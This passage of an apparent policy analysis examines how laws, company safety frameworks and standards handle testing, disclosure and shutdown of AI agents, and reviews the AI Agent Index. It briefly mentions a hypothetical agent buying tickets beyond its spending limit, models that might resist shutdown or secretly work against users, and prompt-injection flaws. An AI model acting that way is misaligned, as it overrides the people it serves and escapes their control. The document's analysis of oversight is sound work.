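Suppose the travel agent starts buying tickets on the cards of everyone in the employer's Hanoi office, and this counts as a serious incident. The travel-software company must fix, suspend or recall the agent, and the company that developed the model may have to act too. The employer must record and report what happened, but Article 12 does not expressly require it to suspend use, a duty the EU's AI Act will place on deployers of high-risk systems.

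Vietnamese officials can act sooner than their European counterparts. Article 12 lets them require a suspension without first giving the provider time to correct the problem. But the article doesn't define a safe state or say who should cancel the tickets.

The duty to notify the authority covers incidents, not tests. If the authority requires a reassessment, it may learn how the agent performs, but Article 12 doesn't entitle the employer or the public to the results. The law's separate rules on classifying and assessing systems determine whether a provider must submit tests before sale. Perez's survey of stop provisions doesn't cover those rules.

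Vietnam's transition rules give older agents more time to comply but also let the authority stop them before a serious incident occurs. Suppose one company launched its agent in Vietnam in February 2026 and a competitor launched an identical one in April. The competitor has had to comply from the start, while the first company has until March 2027. Under Article 35, however, the authority can have the older agent suspended or shut down as soon as it determines that the agent poses a risk of serious harm. For the newer agent, the stop power in Article 12 applies only after a serious incident. The Article 35 power ends with the transition period, when the older agents become subject to the full law.

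## Reading voluntary frameworks and standards

None of the laws described so far entitles the employer in the Copenhagen case to the travel agent's test results, so the employer might look instead at what AI companies have promised voluntarily. The leading developers promise to publish risk assessments of their models and, under some conditions, to hold a model back. But their safety frameworks include no promise to customers that anyone can stop a running agent. The voluntary texts that do cover stopping an agent are mostly standards and guidance for organisations that use AI.

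### The verb, the condition, the decision-maker and the amendment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes the line "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed." How firmly this commits the company depends on the verb ("will delay"), the condition ("as needed"), who decides whether the condition is met, and how the company can change the text.

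The line uses "will", the strongest verb found in such texts, but its condition makes the commitment much weaker. In one of the two scenarios where the line appears, it applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on development and deployment. They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

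Verbs vary a great deal within this one document:

| Anthropic's wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | More than six months without a report |
| "We will work toward a practice of seeking" outside review | Making no effort, which outsiders could hardly prove |
| "we would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover | Refusing to consider a pause |
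| "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (about its recommendations for the whole industry) | Nothing |

An "or" in a commitment can matter as much as the verb. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It could therefore weaken a safeguard and still keep its promise by reporting the change, generally in a later Risk Report. The policy adds only that the company "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

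### Publishing, delaying and stopping

Companies may promise to publish test results, to delay a model's release, or to ensure that someone can stop a running agent. News reports often call either of the last two a "pause". Published test results help the employer before it buys an agent. Delaying a release keeps a dangerous model off the market but does not affect products already in use. If the travel agent has just bought one wrong ticket and is about to buy another, the employer needs the promise that someone can stop it.

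In 2026, the industry mostly debated slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that such proposals leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Each report has to describe the dangers Anthropic considered, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic has to disclose that each redaction exists, and aims to give a brief reason for it.

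These reports cover catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long chapter on whether models might secretly work against the company or its users, and an appendix on how Anthropic monitors and blocks the actions of models it uses internally. An employer could learn a good deal from it about how Anthropic controls its own agents, but little about whether an agent that another company built on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, will respect a €600 limit.

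Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. It must also arrange a public or private review of all or part of a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust approves the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see nearly everything and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

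An outside review of part of the August report shows why this access matters. Anthropic, whose policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2, wrote that AI progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted text and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner's newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, credits a bot as co-author but quotes the documents directly. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold, and METR thought it understated the acceleration.

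METR's independence has limits too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for this work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. For a wider assessment of Anthropic's research, METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, but Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish.

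Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was an automated method, at least as good as the combined efforts of outside bug hunters, for getting past Anthropic's own filters against biological and chemical weapons. Dated goals like this are easier to check than a general promise to improve, but Anthropic grades its own progress, so the evidence that it met this one is its own report.

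### When Anthropic has promised to delay a model

Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

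These commitments don't cover the situation that worries many people most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Neither commitment applies there because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet the threshold is if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment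 is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The difference matters because the promise to delay applies to a highly capable model that exists or is imminent. Even if Anthropic expected one soon, the promise would require a delay only if there were clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. Amodei says that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. The announcement was a serious warning, but it probably didn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

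In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the same essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training and pausing releases are different measures, and neither stops an agent that customers are already running.

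Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it judged a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). The policy sets no conditions for ending such a pause, so the company can resume when it chooses. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, but customers can't treat it as a commitment to delay training again.

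### Why Anthropic changed its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was much broader. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. That commitment didn't depend on what competitors did. The original 2023 policy was slightly less direct. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as saying that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

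Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February. The company's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

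Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks people should judge a change on its merits, without presuming that changing a policy is bad. He argues that a company that fears criticism for every revision will be slow to admit mistakes and will keep rules that don't work. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat changes with such suspicion.

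A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic's staff had told him only that the policy would change as the company learned more, never that it depended on other companies adopting similar rules. He argues that if the policy had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that into it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

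Karnofsky addresses whether the new policy is better, while the critics mainly question whether anyone should have relied on the old one. The critics have the stronger point on reliance, because an unconditional promise gives little protection if the company can make it conditional just as competition becomes intense, which is when people would need it. But "worthless" goes too far, because the published versions let outsiders see exactly what changed and criticise the company for it.

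A revision can narrow a commitment without changing the sentence that states it, so a reader who compares only the sentences containing "pause" or "delay" would miss the change. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, and two of them changed the definition of the research threshold. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. This is a reasonable refinement, because Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, but it also narrows the cases in which the commitments to delay can apply.

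### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out commitments for two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. For the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This condition is stronger than Anthropic's because it doesn't mention competitors. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

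A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic also allows for competition, but it promises a delay only in listed scenarios, whereas OpenAI starts with a general rule and permits exceptions.

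The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing the model. If a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments, which is weaker wording than in California's incident-reporting law.

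Under the same framework, one risk to study is that a future model might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. Even if a model doesn't resist shutdown, an employer can shut it down only if someone has built a way to do so, and the framework doesn't promise that for customers' agents.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments underlie all three documents. Sixteen companies made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for severe risk and publish them in a framework. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. No authority enforces the commitments. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carry them out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of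 proportion to the benefit.

The signatories' promise to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, is the easiest to check. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, compared with twenty signatories. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and adopted a final version in August 2025. It is much harder to find out whether a company followed its framework than whether it published one.

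Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. Anthropic could answer that each signatory defines its own thresholds, and so decides what level of risk is intolerable. If that is right, the most demanding sentence in the commitments sets no fixed standard for signatories.

### The White House Accord

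On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are internal controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord did not rule out future regulation and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

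The accord has no provision for stopping agents. An auditor might find that a company can't shut down its agents quickly, and the board committee might then tell managers to fix the problem, but the accord doesn't guarantee either. It also gives customers no right to see the auditor's findings. By contrast, Illinois's audit law, which starts in 2028, will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted report.

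Some companies already submit to more scrutiny than the accord calls for. Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its systems as employees, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). In a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, it also plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for independent AI assessment. Employee-level access could uncover problems that a document review would miss, though the company still decides how long it lasts.

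### Standards and guidance for organisations that use agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people with clear responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use.

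This trigger suits the Copenhagen case much better than a company's catastrophic-risk threshold does, because buying a €900 fare against instructions is inconsistent with the travel agent's intended use. The item also calls for assigned responsibility, which matters when three companies control different parts of one agent. It doesn't set a time limit or define a safe state, and an organisation can ignore it without penalty.

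ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. Its guidance on technical documentation (Annex B.6.2.7) suggests documenting a plan for managing failures, which might include returning to an earlier version, switching off features or notifying customers. An organisation could follow this guidance by writing a good plan without ever testing whether it can switch the features off.

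Companies can obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The auditor certifies the organisation's management system rather than testing each product, so a certificate is weak evidence about a particular agent, especially one that another company built on the certified company's model. A buyer can ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls that the organisation has adopted and explains any it has left out.

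Newer documents deal with agents directly. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The authority advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make particular people accountable, add technical controls, and help users behave responsibly. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

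| Text | Testing | Disclosure | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Regular safety evaluation, including whether the system can fail safely | Tell those affected about incidents; no call to publish all test results | Mechanisms and assigned responsibility for deactivating a system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Documented checks that the system meets its requirements | Technical documentation for users, partners and authorities, as appropriate | A plan for failures, which may include switching off features |
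| Singapore's framework (2026) | Tests of whole tasks, tool use and compliance with policies | Tell users what the agent can do and who is responsible | Procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline |
| Joint cybersecurity guidance (2026) | Security testing and gradual deployment, starting with low-risk tasks | Mainly logs and monitoring for the organisation itself | Reversible actions and limits on the damage an agent can do |

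All four texts are more useful to the employer than the developers' frameworks are, because they cover ordinary failures and the system as people use it. But they leave much of the work to the employer. None gives the employer a right to the provider's test results, and an employer that rents its agent can take it offline only with the controls the provider has built.

The cybersecurity agencies' emphasis on reversibility comes closest to addressing the problem of the half-finished purchase. For example, the employer could have the agent reserve refundable fares and have a person confirm them at the end of the day. If the agent were stopped, staff could then cancel the reservations. Trips would cost more, which is an example of the efficiency an organisation might have to give up for reversibility.

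NIST's own work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. A related project concerns how an agent proves its identity and what it has permission to do. Identity matters for stopping an agent because an organisation can revoke the agent's access cleanly only if it has its own credentials. If the travel agent logs in as the employee, cutting off the agent locks her out as well. Bills in Congress would give NIST further tasks.

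### How a voluntary text can become binding

A contract is the most direct way to make a voluntary recommendation binding. The employer could copy Singapore's recommendation into its purchase agreement and require the travel-software company to take a malfunctioning agent offline within ten minutes. If the company failed to do so, the employer could claim damages. A large buyer, such as a government department, can do the same for a whole market by making a standard a condition of its tenders. It should ask bidders to demonstrate that they can stop an agent, as well as to provide a certificate.

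Model companies also use contracts to impose duties on their customers. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, partly to add controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* says a qualified person must observe those actions and stop them if needed. So Anthropic requires some customers to have a way to stop running agents, although its own safety policy doesn't promise one. The rule wouldn't normally cover an agent that books flights. Enforcement is also left to Anthropic, so an employer outside the contract might have no claim if the travel-software company ignored the rule.

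Consumer-protection law can make it legally risky to break a public promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The same reasoning could apply to a false claim in a safety policy if it was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their decisions. A regulator can easily check whether a company that says it "will" publish a report every six months has done so, but it is harder to show that a company that "aims" to minimise redactions has broken its promise.

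Securities law now applies to Anthropic too, because its shares began trading in November 2026. A company that misleads investors about something important in its prospectus can face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to be exact. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found the November announcement about the research threshold in the next amendment, but found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. When checking a listed company's safety promises, it therefore helps to read its filings as well.

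Filings can also help identify who has the power to act. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic's filing shows who can pause a release, and suggests that investors test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. But securities law protects investors, so a customer whose agent wasted the travel budget would benefit only indirectly.

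Finally, a statute can give a voluntary text legal effect. Under Texas's AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use it to meet duties that apply to them whether or not they sign. California goes further by requiring large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53.

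According to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so a breach of the policy isn't automatically a breach of California law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This is a critic's description, and SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. But to show that Anthropic broke its duty to follow its own framework, California's Attorney General would have to show that it broke a commitment in the compliance framework.

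## Checking what agent developers disclose

Hardly any of the laws and promises described so far entitle the public to an agent's test results, so outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, the fullest survey of these publications, covers 30 prominent agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries. If the employer in the Copenhagen case can't find any published safety tests of its travel agent, that is probably normal for the market.

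### How the researchers built the Index

The researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them. Besides meeting the four criteria for an agent, a product had to show its importance in at least one of three ways: heavy public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the software site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry groups or safety commitments. The product also had to be publicly available, easy to set up and capable of general tasks. The last condition excludes agents built for a single field, such as travel booking.

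The final 30 agents consist of 12 chat agents, such as ChatGPT Agent; 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet; and 13 enterprise agents, which businesses configure to automate office work.

The Index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Four of the 45 record why the product qualified, and eight cover safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment
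- the kinds of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of internal safety evaluations
- testing by third parties
- benchmark performance
- bug bounties and other channels through which outsiders can report flaws
- known incidents

Seven of the authors filled in the fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations available by 31 December 2025. They opened accounts where they could but did not test any agent. Each author handled certain categories of fields for every product, which helped keep judgements consistent. At least one other author reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

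On 12 December 2025, the team sent the draft entries to the companies and gave them until 11 January to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. The internal checks probably caught most misreadings of public documents, but only the companies could have revealed tests they had never published.

### What developers publish and what they leave out

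| Public information | Agents that have it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance with a recognised standard, mostly for security | 25 |
| A bug bounty or a policy for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A company-wide AI safety framework | 15 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Details of sandboxing | 9 |
| Results of internal safety evaluations | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |
| Testing by a named or described third party | 3 |

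The items near the top of the table describe the company and its procedures. Evidence of how this particular agent behaved in tests, which would help the employer most, is near the bottom. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of those have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The total of 135 empty fields is less informative than these separate counts because it combines different kinds of gap. A buyer has no results to read if the field for internal evaluations is empty, but an empty field for known incidents might mean that nothing has gone wrong.

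Developers are somewhat more open about capability tests than safety tests, but most publish neither. They have published capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five. This is a fairer comparison than the one between safety fields and all other fields. The researchers found no information for 56% of the safety fields, compared with about 8% of the others, but the others include the product's name, price and website, which companies publish to attract customers.

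Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The main findings list four products with agent-specific system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but the case study of ChatGPT Agent lists only two with a "dedicated" card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the AI Agent Index's website entry, *Claude Code*, suggests a reason. The published safety evaluation it lists is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code would therefore count if any published test of agentic behaviour qualifies, but not if the test needs its own document. It is less clear why the lower count omits Codex. None of the 30 products is named Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so its card presumably counts towards one of Google's three entries.

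The figures on outside testing also don't fully add up. The researchers found no information for 23 agents and say third-party testing is documented for three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four unexplained. Claude Code must be one of those four, because its entry lists an outside company's benchmark. This doesn't change the broad result, but anyone citing "four" or "three" should check what the number includes.

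### Enterprise, browser and chat agents

Enterprise agents have the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66% (69 of 104), followed by browser agents at 60% (24 of 40) and chat agents at 44% (42 of 96).

The order of the first two, browser and enterprise agents, isn't reliable. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, put browser agents first with 64% and enterprise agents second with 63%. There are only five browser agents, so a single field changes their share by 2.5 percentage points. The Index also lists the product Browser Use under enterprise agents, although parts of the paper discuss it as a browser agent.

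Chat agents do better in both versions, but this may have more to do with who makes them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which along with Microsoft report most fully on safety, developed 7 of the 12 chat agents, compared with 2 of the 13 enterprise agents and 1 of the 5 browser agents. An agent's category also tells a buyer little about a particular product, since the chat group contains both extremes. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi have information in just one each.

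Enterprise providers publish less partly because they treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but no sandboxing or other containment. A provider that leaves the guardrails to the customer can't publish a test of the finished agent, because the agent isn't finished until the customer configures it. But the provider could still publish a test of a typical configuration, with the default guardrails on and off.

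### American and Chinese developers

Of the 30 agents, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States, 5 from companies in China and 4 from elsewhere. The comparison by country covers company safety frameworks and compliance standards rather than test results. According to the paper's text, only one of the five Chinese agents has a documented safety framework, and only one has documented compliance standards.

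A chart in the conference version by Staufer and colleagues gives different figures for safety frameworks than the text does: 40% of the Chinese agents, 76% of the American ones and 75% of the others. That would mean two Chinese agents instead of one, and 21 agents overall instead of 15. The chart's figures for compliance standards (20%, 95% and 100%) match the text. The gap in compliance documents is therefore well supported, at least for these 30 products, but the size of the gap in safety frameworks is uncertain.

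Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the search for safety frameworks, including those available only in Mandarin, so language alone is unlikely to explain the gap in disclosure. But Chinese rules require companies to send safety assessments to regulators, not to publish them. A Chinese developer may therefore have tested its product more than its public documents show.

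### Why the two editions don't show a trend

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, published the first edition, which covered 67 systems. Putting the two editions side by side is tempting:

| | First edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Developers that replied | 36% | 23% |
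| Public safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Public internal safety evaluations | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Public external testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The percentage of products with disclosures rose, but the number stayed the same or fell, except for safety frameworks. Neither measure reliably shows whether disclosure improved, because the researchers changed which products they included.

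The first edition included 18 academic projects and many specialised systems. The second required products to be important and general-purpose, which favours large companies. Those companies did most of the published testing in 2024, so removing small projects would raise the percentages even if nobody had published anything new. The new criteria probably also explain part of the fall in replies, since academic groups had answered more often.

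The researchers also changed the questions, keeping only 9 the same while adding 16, altering 16 and dropping 8. A better comparison would follow the products that appear in both editions and use only the unchanged questions. Both teams released their data, so someone could attempt this, though the sample would be small.

Even a real rise in the number of completed fields might not mean better safety. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could "game" an index by publishing selective or perfunctory information, which is partly why they chose not to score companies.

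The AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition in June 2026, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out by 4 December. The figures published for the 2025 edition have changed, though. The February press release listed 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns, while the later paper lists 227 empty fields and eight such agents. Anyone using the Index to check a product should start with its entry, follow the archived links, and then look for anything the developer has published since the end of 2025.

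### What other scorecards measure

The best-known transparency scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on what they disclose about their general-purpose models, not their agents. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

That large fall doesn't show that companies became more secretive about safety tests. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the lower scores are in categories such as data sources, computing resources and the effects of models after release. An average can also change when a scorecard's companies or questions change. From a high score, the employer could learn that the model company is fairly open about its model, but nothing about the travel agent's payment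 tool.

Other projects measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers agents, but it collects their results on nine benchmarks and doesn't assess how much their developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues knew of no framework for documenting agents comparable to the two editions of the AI Agent Index. To find out what a developer has disclosed about a particular agent, a buyer therefore has one dated survey of 30 products and must otherwise read the developer's documents.

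### Reading a developer's claims

The travel-software company might write on its website, "Built on a leading model with a full system card. SOC 2 compliant. Independently tested." All of these claims could be true even if no one had checked whether the agent stays under €600.

The system card may not cover the agent. The employer can check whether the card names the product and which tools and permissions the testers gave it. Claude Code is well documented, but its published evaluation is in the card for Opus 4.5, while users can choose other Claude models and the default depends on their subscription. A company that switches its staff to a different model needs the results for that model. The same problem is common among the enterprise platforms, since 9 of the 13 let customers choose the model.

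SOC 2 is an audit standard for how a company protects its customers' data. A good SOC 2 report is a reason to trust the travel-software company with the employee's passport number, but it isn't evidence that the agent will ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. The ISO certificates that developers commonly list have a similar limit. Twenty-five agents have a documented compliance standard, and 25 have no published internal safety results, so a buyer will often find a compliance standard and may mistake it for evidence of safety testing.

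A claim of independent testing is incomplete without the tester, method and results. HubSpot says in its documents on its Breeze agents that PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. The test may have been excellent, but readers can't tell whether PacketLabs attacked the agents themselves or only the website around them, or whether HubSpot fixed what the firm found.

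Third-party testing can also be narrower than the term suggests. Claude Code's entry under third-party testing is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, reported in Anthropic's own system card. An outside benchmark is harder for a developer to tailor to its product than an in-house one, but a reader still needs to know who ran it, who chose which results to publish, and whether the agent's normal safeguards were on.

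If the website mentions no tests, the employer still can't conclude that none took place. The Index uses "None found" when the researchers could find no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something doesn't exist. Many summaries omit this distinction. The University of Cambridge's press release, for instance, says that developers are "withholding" evidence of safety practices, which implies that the evidence exists. The Index can't establish which of those developers, if any, have such evidence.

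The employer can settle much of this by asking the travel-software company when it last tested the complete agent, which model and tools it tested, how many purchases over the limit were attempted, and how many went through. A company that has tested its payment limit should be able to answer within a day or two.

### Why developers publish so little

Developers could give good reasons for not publishing safety-test results, most obviously that the results can help attackers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledged that their own work documenting gaps could also lead attackers to weak products, and they used only information that was already public.

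The objection justifies withholding the details of attacks, but not whole evaluations. OpenAI published the results of its prompt-injection tests of ChatGPT Agent but withheld the attacks. Silence also doesn't keep flaws hidden for long. The Index records publicly documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents. A small provider with a serious unfixed flaw has a good case for delaying publication until it has a fix, but a much weaker case for refusing to say whether it ran a test.

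Commercial confidentiality explains some of the pattern. Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed source, and a provider may regard its scaffold as its main asset, especially if it pays to use another company's model. But a company can report that its agent exceeded a spending limit in 3 of 500 attempts without revealing how the scaffold works. Some developers already publish capability scores without disclosing such details. Staufer and colleagues note that the agents with these scores often lack published safety evaluations. They call this imbalance a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes reassuring principles and is selective about the evidence. The Index documents the imbalance but can't establish the motive for it. A provider might fear that a poor safety score would reduce sales, but buyers have no reason to accept that as grounds for secrecy.

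The argument from duplicate testing is that companies building products on a model needn't repeat the tests the model's developer has already done. This argument has some merit. Almost all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues accept that evaluators can save effort by concentrating on a few models. A travel-software company, for example, doesn't need to retest whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

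It does need to test what happens when the model has a payment card, because nobody else has tested that combination and, as in the simulated bank, tools can change how often a model breaks a rule. OpenAI's own practice also counts against the argument, since it published a separate system card for ChatGPT Agent even though it had already tested its models. However, its Atlas browser and AgentKit platform don't appear among the products with agent-specific system cards.

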